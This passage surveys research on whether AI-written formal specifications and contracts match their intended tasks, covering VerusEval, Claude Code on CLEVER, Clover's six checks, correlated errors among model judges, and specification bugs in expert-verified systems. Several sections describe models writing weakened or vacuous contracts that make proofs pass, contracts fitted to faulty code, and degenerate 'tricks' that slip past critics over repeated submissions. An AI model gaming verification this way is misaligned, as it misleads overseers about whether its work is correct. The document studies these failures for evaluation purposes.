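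Zaremski and Wing also define a "generalized match", which compares each contract as a whole:

$$(P \Rightarrow Q) \Rightarrow (P_0 \Rightarrow Q_0).$$

An input that the reference excludes makes P₀ false and the right-hand side true, so it can't make the comparison fail. This form also gives the correct result for the earlier, more generous contract that specifies a return value of 0 for an empty list. But a failed generalized match doesn't show whether the precondition or the postcondition caused the failure.

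Wang and colleagues compare postconditions on all inputs, so each failure identifies one part of the contract, though some failures are false alarms. If Verus proves all four implications, the contracts are equivalent. If it fails to prove one, the contracts may differ only on inputs that the preconditions forbid.

### Failed proofs and counterexamples

As in the vacuity tests, a proof can fail even though the claim is true. Silva and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the sums of neighbouring elements in a list. Its contract fixes the length of the result and the value of every element, so only one result is possible. But Dafny failed to prove that any two results satisfying the contract must be equal, because it doesn't automatically infer that two sequences are equal when their elements are. Adding assertions about the elements made the proof succeed. A script that compares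 thousands of contracts won't usually include the assertions a particular proof needs.

A counterexample, such as the output 9 for [1, 2], shows that the implication is false. Fischer and Snelting's library search looked for counterexamples in small finite models before it called a theorem prover. This quickly eliminates many false implications, but it can also eliminate true ones. For example, the statement that every number has a larger one is false in a model that contains only the numbers 0 to 7.

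Evaluations should at least keep failed proofs separate from confirmed differences. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), an evaluation system for Lean specifications, also records timeouts and tool failures separately, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a score of zero.

### VerusEval

Wang and colleagues applied the four implications in October 2026, using 762 self-contained tasks from five collections. Each task has code and a reference contract that Verus accepts. Four systems for generating verified Rust wrote contracts and proofs, using GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-Coder. The 18 configurations, which varied the system, the model and whether the prompt included worked examples, produced 13,716 files.

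Verus accepted 7,134 of the files, and 7,081 of those contained the required function. Wang and colleagues ran three semantic checks on each of these 7,081 files: the vacuity tests described earlier, a suite of examples, and the comparison with the reference.

| Check | Files flagged | Share of accepted files |
|---|---|---|
| Verus proved the contract vacuous | 104 | 1.5% |
| The contract failed an example | 1,672 | 23.6% |
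| Verus rejected at least one implication | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| Any of these | 3,790 | 53.5% |

Only 2,995 files (42.3%) passed all three checks. Another 296 files had no flag, but at least one check on each was incomplete. Counting these as passes would raise the share to 46.5%.

Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references. It proved 69.4% at least as strong and 55.2% at most as strong. Among files that passed type-checking but failed verification, only 14.5% had an equivalent contract, so acceptance is some evidence of equivalence.

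A flagged contract is not necessarily faulty. Of the 3,790 flagged files, 44.7% had solid evidence against them: either a failed example, which usually supplies a counterexample, or a contract that Verus had proved vacuous. Another 55.0% were flagged only because proofs of implications failed. These groups make up about 24% and 29% of all accepted files, so the share of contracts that really differ from their references could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half.

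Among the files with a rejected implication, Verus proved 1,599 contracts at least as strong as the reference and only 599 at most as strong. This is surprising because verifier acceptance favours weak contracts. Verus proved neither relation for the other 1,567.

A contract that is stronger than its reference can be better or worse. The model may have added a guarantee that the task requires and the reference lacks. Or it may have turned incidental behavior of the code into a requirement, as in the earlier search contract that required the first position when any matching position was acceptable. Both kinds of contract fail Q₀ ⇒ Q, so the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

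### What the example suites missed

VerusEval also measures how much a suite of examples can establish about a contract. Its suites contain 11,641 examples of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. Of the 4,749 accepted files that passed every available example, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to their references.

Some of that gap comes from failed proofs, so Wang and colleagues also tested the suites on contracts with known faults. They started from 395 files whose contracts were equivalent to the reference and made small changes, such as replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0 or deleting a clause. They kept a changed contract only if Verus still accepted the file and confirmed that the new condition was strictly stronger or weaker. This left 943 variants:

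| Change to the contract | Variants | Detected by the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 |
| Total | 943 | 771 |

The examples detected 81.8% of the variants but no stronger postconditions. A suite can expose a stronger postcondition only if it includes a correct output that the contract forbids. The correct outputs in these suites came from running the reference implementation. Verus had proved that the code in the file meets the stronger postcondition, so if that code and the reference implementation return the same results, every correct output in the suite meets it too. For example, if the code searches for 7 in [7, 7] and returns position 0, the suite lists 0 but not 1, even if the task allows both.

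The tests also missed weaker preconditions, but these misses were easier to avoid. In one task, deleting the condition N > 0 made the contract accept inputs with N = 0. The suite didn't catch this because every invalid input in it broke some other condition, such as the array having length N, so the weakened contract still rejected them all. Wang and colleagues recommend including invalid inputs that each violate a different condition, and wrong outputs that each violate a different guarantee.

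These detection rates apply to small artificial edits, and naturally occurring faults may be easier or harder to find. Wang and colleagues used the reference contracts and implementations to label the examples, so the suites also share any faults in the references. When a suite and a logical comparison agree, their results are therefore not independent evidence.

### Higher acceptance without better contracts

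Verifier acceptance was a poor way to rank the systems. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its files accepted and StarVerus, built by several of the same researchers, got 73.4%. But Verus proved 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. AutoVerus was at a disadvantage here because its developers built it to write proofs for existing contracts, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it.

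With Qwen3-Coder, StarVerus's acceptance rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than that of VeruSAGE, another system originally designed for proofs. But the two systems were within half a point of each other on equivalence and on both one-sided comparisons. Similarly, within StarVerus, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 points higher than Llama's on the tasks where both had scores, but the two models' contracts did not clearly differ in how they compared with the references.

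A likely explanation is that acceptance depends on skills that have little to do with understanding the task. A file has to parse, pass Rust's type checks and contain a proof that Verus can complete. A model can get better at all of this while writing the same contracts as before, or it can make the proofs easier by writing weaker contracts.

Higher acceptance sometimes came with better contracts. In two of the four comparisons between systems, the system with the higher acceptance rate also led on most measures. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised StarVerus's acceptance by 17 to 38 points, depending on the model, and improved most measures of quality. So acceptance can help filter individual files, even though it is unreliable for choosing between systems. Each configuration made only one attempt per task, so the study doesn't show how much the rankings would vary from run to run.

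### Defects in the references

All these comparisons assume that the reference is right. Wang and colleagues tested that assumption by using the generated contracts to look for suspicious references. One sign was that Verus had proved the reference itself vacuous. Another was that accepted contracts from at least three models were stronger than the reference in the same way.

The search selected 61 of the 762 references. Two judges compared each with its implementation, and an expert decided the final labels. They found 36 candidate defects: 20 missing guarantees, 7 incorrect constraints, 6 vacuous contracts and 3 properties that a Verus contract can't express.

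The search picked out the 61 references most likely to be faulty, and nobody reviewed the other 701, so 36 out of 61 is not an estimate of how often references are wrong. The judges also compared the contracts with the code rather than with what the task required, so some of the 36 may be deliberate simplifications.

The reference for `min_array`, which finds the smallest element of an array, was missing the same guarantee as the weak version of `Max`, that the result is in the array. According to a comment in the file, the guarantee was lost in translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included it, so all 11 failed the comparison because they were stronger than the reference.

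Wang and colleagues added the clause to the reference, along with the loop invariants needed to prove it. Verus accepted the repaired version with the code unchanged, and 10 of the 11 generated contracts were then equivalent to it. The last one failed only because the comparison of postconditions didn't assume that the array was non-empty. False alarms can therefore come from a weak reference or from comparing contracts on disallowed inputs.

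Agreement among models can help find such gaps, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. The models may all have followed the code or made the same unwarranted assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend adopting a shared guarantee only if the task requires it.

People who grade contracts also seem to miss omissions. Silva and colleagues checked 218 methods from a collection whose creators had labelled each contract strong or weak by hand. They found 20 wrong labels, 19 of them on contracts that were labelled strong but permit more than one result.

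### Claude Code on CLEVER

CLEVER requires a model's Lean specification to be equivalent to a reference. The model writes the specification from an English description without seeing the reference, then has to prove the two equivalent. It must also write a program and prove it correct against the reference. Thakur and colleagues chose the reference over the model's own specification for this step so that the assessment of the program wouldn't depend on whether the model had specified the task correctly.

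In the original tests, models completed only one task from start to finish, but a year later the coding agent Claude Code did far better. The first version of *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, May 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the tasks. For 98.1% of the tasks whose premises were consistent, it completed the whole process of writing a specification and a program and proving the program correct.

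The revised version by Sosso and colleagues adds two agents and reports that Claude succeeded end to end on 151 of 157 tasks (96.2%). It leaves out four tasks with faults in the parts that a model can't change, including one that would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture. In the new figure, a task counts as a success only if both the specification and the proof are valid. Claude proved programs correct against its own specifications for 154 tasks, which is 98.1% of 157, so the earlier figure may not have required valid specifications.

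By CLEVER's own rule, Claude completed only 59 of the 161 tasks in its first run, proving its specification equivalent to the reference in each. It blamed 66 of the failures on the reference, 9 on its own specification, and 1 on both. Another 4 attempts ran out of time. In the remaining 22 cases, it argued that the specification and the reference were different but defensible readings of the description.

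The 80 faulty references explain much of the gap. But even sound references could reject reasonable specifications, and 13 of them never matched anything Claude wrote. One of these 13 is for a task that asks for a root of a polynomial. The reference accepts an approximate root, but the description mentions neither approximation nor a tolerance, so Claude's specifications all required an exact one. Those specifications followed the description closely, but they couldn't have led to a working program, because CLEVER requires the answer to be a fraction and some of the polynomials have no such root.

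Sosso and colleagues tried to get around the ambiguity by asking Claude to list all the admissible readings of a task. It produced 290 specifications for 105 tasks, but only 15 proved equivalent to the reference. Better instructions raised the number of valid specifications from 147 to 157, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56.

The way CLEVER states equivalence has a further weakness. Write S(f, x) for the claim that program f meets the generated specification on input x, and S₀(f, x) for the same claim about the reference. The theorem to prove is

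$$\forall f:\; (\forall x:\; S(f,x)) \Leftrightarrow (\forall x:\; S_0(f,x)).$$

The equivalence theorem states that exactly the same programs meet both specifications, which is true whenever no program can meet either. For example, without the precondition that the list is non-empty, no program can meet the contract for a maximum or the one for a minimum, because an empty list has no element to return. The two contracts would therefore count as equivalent. Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind, both on tasks that already had a known fault. Comparing the specifications separately for each input and output would prevent this, since the two contracts require different outputs for the list [1, 2].

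Comparing specifications exposed faults in the references that proving programs correct had missed. In 34 of 81 tasks (the 80 with faulty references and one with a faulty helper function), Claude proved a program correct against the faulty reference or helper. It did so in 13 of the 17 tasks where the fault appeared to make the reference weaker, but in only 21 of the other 64, as one would expect if weak contracts are easier to satisfy.

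### Who judged the specifications valid

The 98.8% figure is much less certain than a proof of equivalence, because Claude judged whether its own specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected its output for evident errors and found its reasoning reliable, and CLEVER's team reviewed the findings about the references. But nobody outside the study checked all the specifications that Claude called valid, and later attempts to prove programs correct sometimes revealed faults in them.

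The evidence for the faults in the references is stronger. At least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 reported a fault in the reference in 77 of the 81 flawed tasks. The models might have seen CLEVER during training, but memorising its references would have made them more likely to reproduce the faults than to report them. In a sample of 16 tasks, GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff predates CLEVER, flagged 7 of the 9 flawed references and none of the other 7.

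### Weighing the two studies

VerusEval's 42.3% and the CLEVER study's 98.8% measure different things. VerusEval's figure includes only specifications proved equivalent to a reference, while the CLEVER study's also includes those that differ from the reference for what Claude considered a good reason.

The gap disappears when only equivalence to the reference is counted. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts in VerusEval equivalent, and Claude proved equivalence for 41.6% of all CLEVER tasks across its three runs. These figures have different denominators. The VerusEval figure excludes files that Verus rejected, and accepted files with an equivalent contract make up only about 24% of all the files generated. In CLEVER, Claude had several attempts at many of the tasks.

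The models and tools also differ. VerusEval mostly tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, while the CLEVER study used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Verus had 20 seconds to prove each implication automatically, with longer retries for attempts that didn't finish. In the CLEVER study, Claude could spend up to an hour on a proof, search Lean's libraries and respond to error messages. Claude was therefore much less likely than Verus to leave a true equivalence unproved. Only 4 of the failures in its first run were timeouts.

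The result also depends on the judge. VerusEval asked a language model to rate how well each contract fitted its code, and the accepted contracts averaged 0.93 out of 1. When the model compared them with the references instead, the average was 0.78. Neither score measures whether a specification fits its English description, but both are far above the 46.8% that Verus could prove equivalent.

On the 80 CLEVER tasks without a known fault in the reference or its helper functions, Claude's rate of proved equivalence rose to 81.3%. This is probably the best single indication of what a capable agent can do when the reference is sound, because it doesn't rely on the agent's opinion of its own work. The tasks are short functions from HumanEval, whose descriptions and Python solutions have been public since 2021. VerusEval has no comparable figure because nobody has audited all of its references.

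## Agreement among description, contract and code

Most real tasks come with an English description but no reference contract. A model that writes verified software adds a contract and code, and a tool can check whether all three agree, in the hope that a mistake in one will conflict with the others. The verifier already checks the code against the contract, but comparing either with the description requires a language model.

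### Clover's six checks

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023) fully developed this idea for Dafny in *Clover*. Their method compares each pair of artefacts in both directions, which makes six checks. In five of them, GPT-4 writes one artefact from another, and the system tests whether the result is equivalent to the existing version.

| Check | GPT-4 writes | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code meets contract | Nothing | Dafny's proof |
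| Contract to code | New code | Outputs on five test inputs |
| Description to contract | A new contract | Dafny's proof that the two contracts are equivalent |
| Contract to description | A new description | GPT-4, in a separate call |
| Description to code | New code | Outputs on five test inputs |
| Code to description | A new description | GPT-4, in a separate call |

Suppose the contract of `Max` lacks `r in s`. Dafny accepts the code, so the first check passes. But if GPT-4 writes a new contract from "return the largest element", it will probably include the missing clause. Dafny then can't prove the two contracts equivalent, and the program fails the third check.

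Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook-level programs with handwritten descriptions and contracts. A program had to pass all six checks. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when each check had one attempt, and 52 (87%) when a check passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. GPT-4's mistakes in Dafny syntax caused most of the rejections. The researchers also made four faulty versions of each program by changing the description, the contract or two artefacts together. Clover rejected all 240 faulty versions, although Dafny had accepted them.

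When only the contract was weaker, the most effective check was trying to prove it equivalent to a new contract. The proof failed for all 60 programs, even with ten attempts. Writing new code from the weak contract exposed only 16 of the weak contracts, probably because GPT-4 guessed what the contract was meant to require. Translating the contract into English exposed 13. GPT-4 noticed contradictions between two descriptions but often missed omissions, which are the usual fault in a weak contract.

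Clover also did well at catching GPT-4's own mistakes. GPT-4 made 20 attempts to write code and a contract from each description. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of the 60 tasks and never accepted a wrong one. Of the 50 Dafny programs in an existing collection, 33 were within Clover's scope. It accepted 24 of these, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 were faulty.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small programs and a 2023 model. Even if the 60 programs were a random sample, finding no false acceptances would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Clover also requires the description to determine a single output for every input, which rules out a search that may return any matching position.

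Sun and colleagues never changed the description, contract and code together in their 240 faulty versions, because the result would be either nonsense or a correct program for some other task. That is reasonable if somebody has already checked the description. But a model that misreads a request and then writes a description, contract and code to match also produces a correct program for some other task, and the 240 versions don't include that kind of error.

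### When agreement is evidence

The argument for relying on agreement has three premises. The first is that the checks detect when two artefacts differ in meaning, which Clover's experiments mostly support. The second is that a faulty artefact differs from a correct one, so if all three agree, they are either all correct or all wrong in the same way. This follows almost from logic alone when the task has one right answer per input. The third is that artefacts are rarely wrong in the same way, and whether this holds depends on how the errors arise.

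Let r be the probability that two artefacts are both right, and q the probability that they contain the same error. If they agree, the probability that they are wrong is

$$\frac{q}{q+r}.$$

Suppose a contract and a program are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and each is equally likely to be any of ten mistakes, both contain the same mistake only 0.1% of the time. Now suppose one model writes both from a single reading of the task. It misreads the task 8% of the time, which puts the same mistake in both. It also makes separate slips in about 2% of contracts and 2% of programs, so each is still wrong about 10% of the time.

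| Source of errors | Both right | Same error | Wrong, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 81% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mostly one shared misreading | 88% | 7.7% | 8% |
| Only the shared misreading | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Both artefacts contain the same error 77 times as often in the second case as in the first. In the second case, agreement reduces the chance of error only from 10% to 8%, and in the last case it provides no information about whether the artefacts are correct. Artefacts that share errors also agree more often, so a high rate of agreement is not reassuring in itself.

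The same problem appears in Clover's mathematical analysis of a single reconstruction check. For a pair of artefacts that don't match, the probability of accepting them is at most

$$c_0 + (1-c_0)\,(p\,u + 1 - p).$$

Here c₀ is the share of mismatched pairs in which the second artefact is still what the model would most often write from the first. The other term covers matches by chance, where u is the small probability that the model writes some other particular meaning, and p is the probability that its answers are concentrated enough for this bound to hold. Sun and colleagues assume that c₀ is close to 0.

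That is plausible if somebody else made the mistake. But if the model wrote a contract by misreading a description, it may well misread the description again when it reconstructs the contract. For such pairs, c₀ could be close to 1. In the earlier tournament task, a model that took the question to be about match outcomes would again write 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Dafny would prove the two contracts equivalent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Clover can't detect an edge case that the description, contract and code all miss. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments.

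The six checks aren't independent. Multiplying their separate acceptance rates for correct programs predicts that 59% would pass all six, but 75% did so on the first attempt, because easy programs tended to pass every check.

### Contracts written with faulty code in view

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often a model's contract agrees with a wrong program. They collected 903 wrong answers that people had submitted to programming contests and rewrote them as C functions. They gave each model the task description and the faulty code without saying that the code was faulty. The model then wrote a contract in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the code met the contract, which should fail if the contract is faithful to the task description.

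The proof succeeded for 83 of the wrong programs with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro's and 33 with GPT-5.5's. Contracts that followed the faulty code outnumbered those that were merely too weak by 48 to 35 for GPT-5.4-mini, 36 to 33 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 27 to 6 for GPT-5.5. This split came from running the contracts on test cases and agreed only moderately with human labels, so the small difference for DeepSeek-v4-pro is weak evidence that either kind is more common.

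These counts, between 4% and 9% of the wrong programs, make the contracts look safer than they were. Frama-C rarely completed a proof for any program with a loop, right or wrong. Programs without loops give a fairer comparison. Among contracts with valid syntax, these shares led to a successful proof:

| Model | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 64% | 26% |
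| GPT-5.4-mini | 64% | 36% |

A successful proof is therefore evidence that the program is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on which model wrote the contract. If half of the programs were wrong, 13% of those verified with GPT-5.5's contracts would be wrong, compared with 36% of those verified with GPT-5.4-mini's. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse.

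### Ways to make the artefacts more independent

The obvious remedy is to hide the code while the model writes the contract, but fewer contracts then lead to a proof. On correct programs, 18.5% of contracts led to a proof when the model saw both the description and the code, but only 9.3% did when it saw the description and the function's signature. Much of the drop occurred because a model can't write invariants for a loop it hasn't seen. For programs without loops, the rate still fell from 57% to 42%.

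For example, one task is to count the cells in the nth diamond of a series, where each diamond is built from the one before. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the contract, and Frama-C immediately proved that the code met it. Given the description as well, GPT-5.5 defined the number of cells recursively, as the description does. Proving that this definition matches the formula takes induction, which Frama-C couldn't do automatically, so the proof failed. A proof of the second contract would have been better evidence because that contract didn't come from the code.

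Wang, Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the model first worked out the precondition and postcondition from the description alone, then saw the code and wrote the full contract. The share of wrong programs that received a faithful contract barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.1%. Further rounds of revision, with the verifier's messages and a model as judge, raised it to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision than without it, perhaps because the revisions moved some contracts towards the faulty code. The procedure allowed the model to change its first version after seeing the code. A stricter system could freeze the postcondition and let the model add only proof aids.

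A model that starts in a fresh context no longer sees its earlier answer, but it can still fail on the same problems. In the *Verus-SpecGym* experiments, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted all 581 contracts three times. All three attempts failed on 142 problems, compared with about 47 expected if the failures had been independent. Failures also overlapped across models from different developers. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all failed on 95 problems, compared with about 27 expected under independence. Some problems are harder than others, and two failed contracts need not contain the same error. Still, multiplying the models' error rates would make a joint failure look much rarer than it is.

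Research on models as judges in other fields has also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which used datasets of human preferences, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge. Switching to another company's model is easy and may help, but it doesn't justify treating the second opinion as independent.

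A description written by the person who wants the program comes from outside the model. Clover's tests had such descriptions, which may explain much of its success. If a model also writes the description, for instance by documenting its own code, the description, contract and code can all agree about the wrong task. A model can still misread a human description, but its contract and code may then conflict with that description.

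### Translating the contract back into English

Back-translation turns a contract into prose so that a person or a model can compare it with the request. *VeriEquivBench* used a version of this to show that its museum contract was weak. A more recent tool, claimcheck, back-translates Dafny lemmas that supposedly express a requirement. Its announcement, *New open tool*, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a proof guarantees and what somebody wanted it to guarantee.

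By default, one Claude model translates the lemmas without seeing the requirements, and another compares the translations with the requirements. Hiding the requirements matters because a model that has just read "the counter is never negative" may read that meaning into a weaker lemma.

Socket's *claimcheck* page reports a test on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bad because they were tautologies, had weakened postconditions or covered too few cases. With separate models for translation and comparison, the tool was right in 104 of 108 judgements over three runs (96.3%). A single prompt that asked for translation before comparison scored 86.1%, and the coding agent Claude Code, which saw everything at once, scored 69.4%.

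This supports keeping the two steps apart, though Claude Code also used a different general prompt and no structured output. The accuracy figures are less informative about the risk of accepting a bad lemma. A tool that approved everything would score 77.8%, because 28 of the 36 lemmas were good. The best version's four errors could all have been approvals of bad lemmas, which would be 4 of 24, or 17%, or they could all have been false alarms.

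Back-translation works best when the contract's meaning makes the fault visible. For example, the faulty leap-year contract becomes "true exactly when the year is divisible by 4", which is easy to compare with the calendar's leap-year rule. But Clover's results suggest that comparing two pieces of prose is a poor way to find a missing clause. Omissions are harder to overlook when a tool can turn the request into a second contract and compare the two contracts by proof.

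### AxDafny's reviewer

AxDafny uses a language-model critic more narrowly, to look for tricks that remain after a file has passed automatic checks for altered contracts and bypassed proofs and Dafny has verified it. After a failure, the model that writes the code receives the critic's objections or Dafny's errors, sometimes with a counterexample, along with its previous attempt and a running summary of lessons from earlier ones. It has up to 20 attempts. The 56.4% success rate reported earlier breaks down into 75% on easy problems, 52% on medium ones and 28% on hard ones. On DafnyBench, AxDafny scored 6.5 percentage points above the previous best.

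The reviewer's job is easier than judging whether a contract captures a request, because a predicate that has become `true` is visible in the file and spotting it takes no knowledge of what the user wanted. Breen and colleagues don't report how many tricks the reviewer caught or missed, so the success rates aren't evidence that the reviewer works.

The model that flagged 14 of the benchmark's contracts had the harder task, because it compared each contract with its problem statement. In one of the 14, a sequence represented a set of chosen objects, but the contract allowed duplicates. Nobody has reported how many faulty contracts the model missed.

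### How often critics accept a faulty answer

The most direct measurement for contracts is the earlier *Verus-SpecGym* result. Given the problem statement and a few test cases, GPT-5.3-Codex approved 26% of its own faulty contracts and rejected only 8% of the 336 contracts that passed the benchmark's tests. The review is a useful filter, since 36% of all the contracts were faulty but only 14% of the approved ones were. It is still far from a guarantee, and the true figures may be worse because some contracts that passed may have faults that the tests missed.

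Critics can also judge whether code matches its description without using the contract. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes the program's state in English at each step before giving a verdict. It accepted 6% of wrong programs with GPT-5.5, 20% with GPT-5.4-mini and 25% with DeepSeek-v4-pro. When the method also traced loops through several passes, the share of wrong programs accepted with GPT-5.5 rose to 34%.

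Critics can also err by rejecting correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models on three collections of short programs and found that they often did so, especially when the prompt asked for explanations and corrections. They accepted faulty code less often, but still too often to ignore. A critic's judgment also depends on what it is shown. The judge that Wang and colleagues used in VerusEval had to infer the intent from the code, and it gave accepted files an average score of 0.93.

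A critic's error rate for a single judgement also understates the risk when a model can submit repeatedly. If a critic misses 5% of degenerate answers and a model submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes that the critic's errors are independent across attempts. A critic that always misses a particular trick would do worse against it, because the first attempt would succeed.

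## Specification errors when experts are in charge

Experts who build verified systems also write incomplete specifications. IronSpec's developers found ten faults in the specifications of open-source verified systems, and people had written all of those specifications. Expert projects therefore offer a comparison for model-written contracts, but only if one separates specification errors from other failures in verified systems.

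The proof for a whole system has the form

$$A \Rightarrow (C \text{ meets } S),$$

where C is the code, S the specification, and A everything the proof takes for granted about the processor, the operating system and the network. If S differs from the intent, the system has a specification error. If A is false, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the machine in the rack. And if the verification tool is faulty, there may be no theorem at all.

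### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for all these kinds of error in three research prototypes. IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi, written in the proof assistant Coq, each make a group of servers act as one so that the service survives a server crash. Chapar, also written in Coq, is a data store that should never show a client an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the request it answers.

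The researchers read the code and specifications, guessed which assumptions might be wrong, and tested each guess. They also ran the systems with a fuzzer, a tool that disturbs a program's inputs or surroundings. It duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it, and they tried bugs already known from unverified systems. The search took more than eight months and produced 16 bugs:

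| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified interface code | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Distributed protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interface code, or "shim layer", connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to read from the network returns a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. Chapar's servers applied an update again if the network duplicated the packet, which could overwrite a newer value with an older one. Another crash happened when a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory because a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use.

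Most of these are false assumptions (A) about code outside the proof, much like the unproved contract of `Find`.

The worst of the tool bugs was in NuBuild, the program that ran Dafny on IronFleet's files. NuBuild stopped reading Dafny's output after the line that counted errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the solver had crashed. When the solver crashed, NuBuild accepted any program, even one that asserted `false`. IronFleet shipped with mismatched libraries that caused this crash.

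### The two specification bugs

IronFleet's specification didn't require the servers to carry out each request only once. A client that gets no reply has to resend its request, and the network can also deliver duplicates, so the code kept track of requests it had already handled. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this tracking, and the program still verified. They also combined the specification with that of IronFleet's sample application, a counter, and proved in Dafny that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

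The developers agreed that the guarantee was missing but didn't consider this a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of correct behaviour didn't include the guarantee, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The gap could still have surprised a programmer who expected the usual guarantee, and the researchers admit that it wasn't obvious to them at first.

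Chapar's specification bug was in a sample client that uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. Another client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. In Dafny's notation, the check amounted to this:

```dafny
if post == "Uploaded" {
  assert post != "";
}
```

The assertion follows from the condition above it, so it can't fail. The author meant to write `photo != ""`. Here an expert wrote a tautology much like the model-written ones described earlier. The omission in IronFleet is a clear case of underspecification.

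Neither bug made a running server misbehave, so a fuzzer couldn't have found them. That may be one reason the study found 11 bugs in the interface code and only 2 in specifications. After finding the IronFleet bug, the researchers built a tool that disables random pieces of Dafny code and checks whether the program still verifies. For three functions chosen by hand, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the bug.

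The study also provides strong evidence for verification. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. In one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but finding no protocol bugs in eight months of searching is still impressive.

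Fonseca and colleagues argue that redundancy protects verified components, because a component can violate a property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. The code can also make up for a gap in the specification. IronFleet's specification did not cover duplicates, but its developers still handled them in the code because they knew what such a system is for.

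### A proof about the wrong property

The best-known case of a proof that left out an important security property concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the negotiated key secret, and that nobody published an attack on it for more than a decade.

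In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the four-message handshake that WPA2 uses to set up Wi-Fi encryption. The device installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth. If the fourth is lost, the access point resends the third. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device install the same key again. This resets the counter that should make the encryption of every packet different, although it doesn't reveal the key.

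WPA2 encrypts a message m by combining it with a stream of bits k that depends on the key and the counter. If the counter repeats, so does k. Two encrypted messages then satisfy

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2,$$

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit. The unknown k has dropped out, so an attacker who can guess one message can read the other.

The 2005 theorem about the WPA2 handshake is still true. It states that the key stays secret, but users also needed a guarantee that no device would use the same key and counter twice. Leaving out that guarantee was a specification error, like omitting the `multiset` clause from a sorting contract. It was harder to see because installing a key looks like a detail of the software rather than part of the handshake.

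Other researchers later built a model in which an attacker can exploit a repeated counter. They found the attacks in the model when it lacked the countermeasures, and with two rounds of patches they could prove that the keys protecting a device's own traffic were safe. The work took about 12 person-months. Much of that time went into understanding the standard, and automating proofs doesn't remove that work.

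### Errors that no specification would have caught

CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues. None of the CompCert bugs was in the optimisation stages that the proof covered, although the other compilers had many bugs in those stages. CompCert's wrong output came from its unverified front end.

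The CompCert compiler produced an instruction for the PowerPC processor with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the proof's model of the processor set no limit on that field. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction. Like a faulty specification, the model was a faulty formal description written by an expert, but it described the processor rather than what the user wanted, so more careful thought about the user's intent wouldn't have fixed the error.

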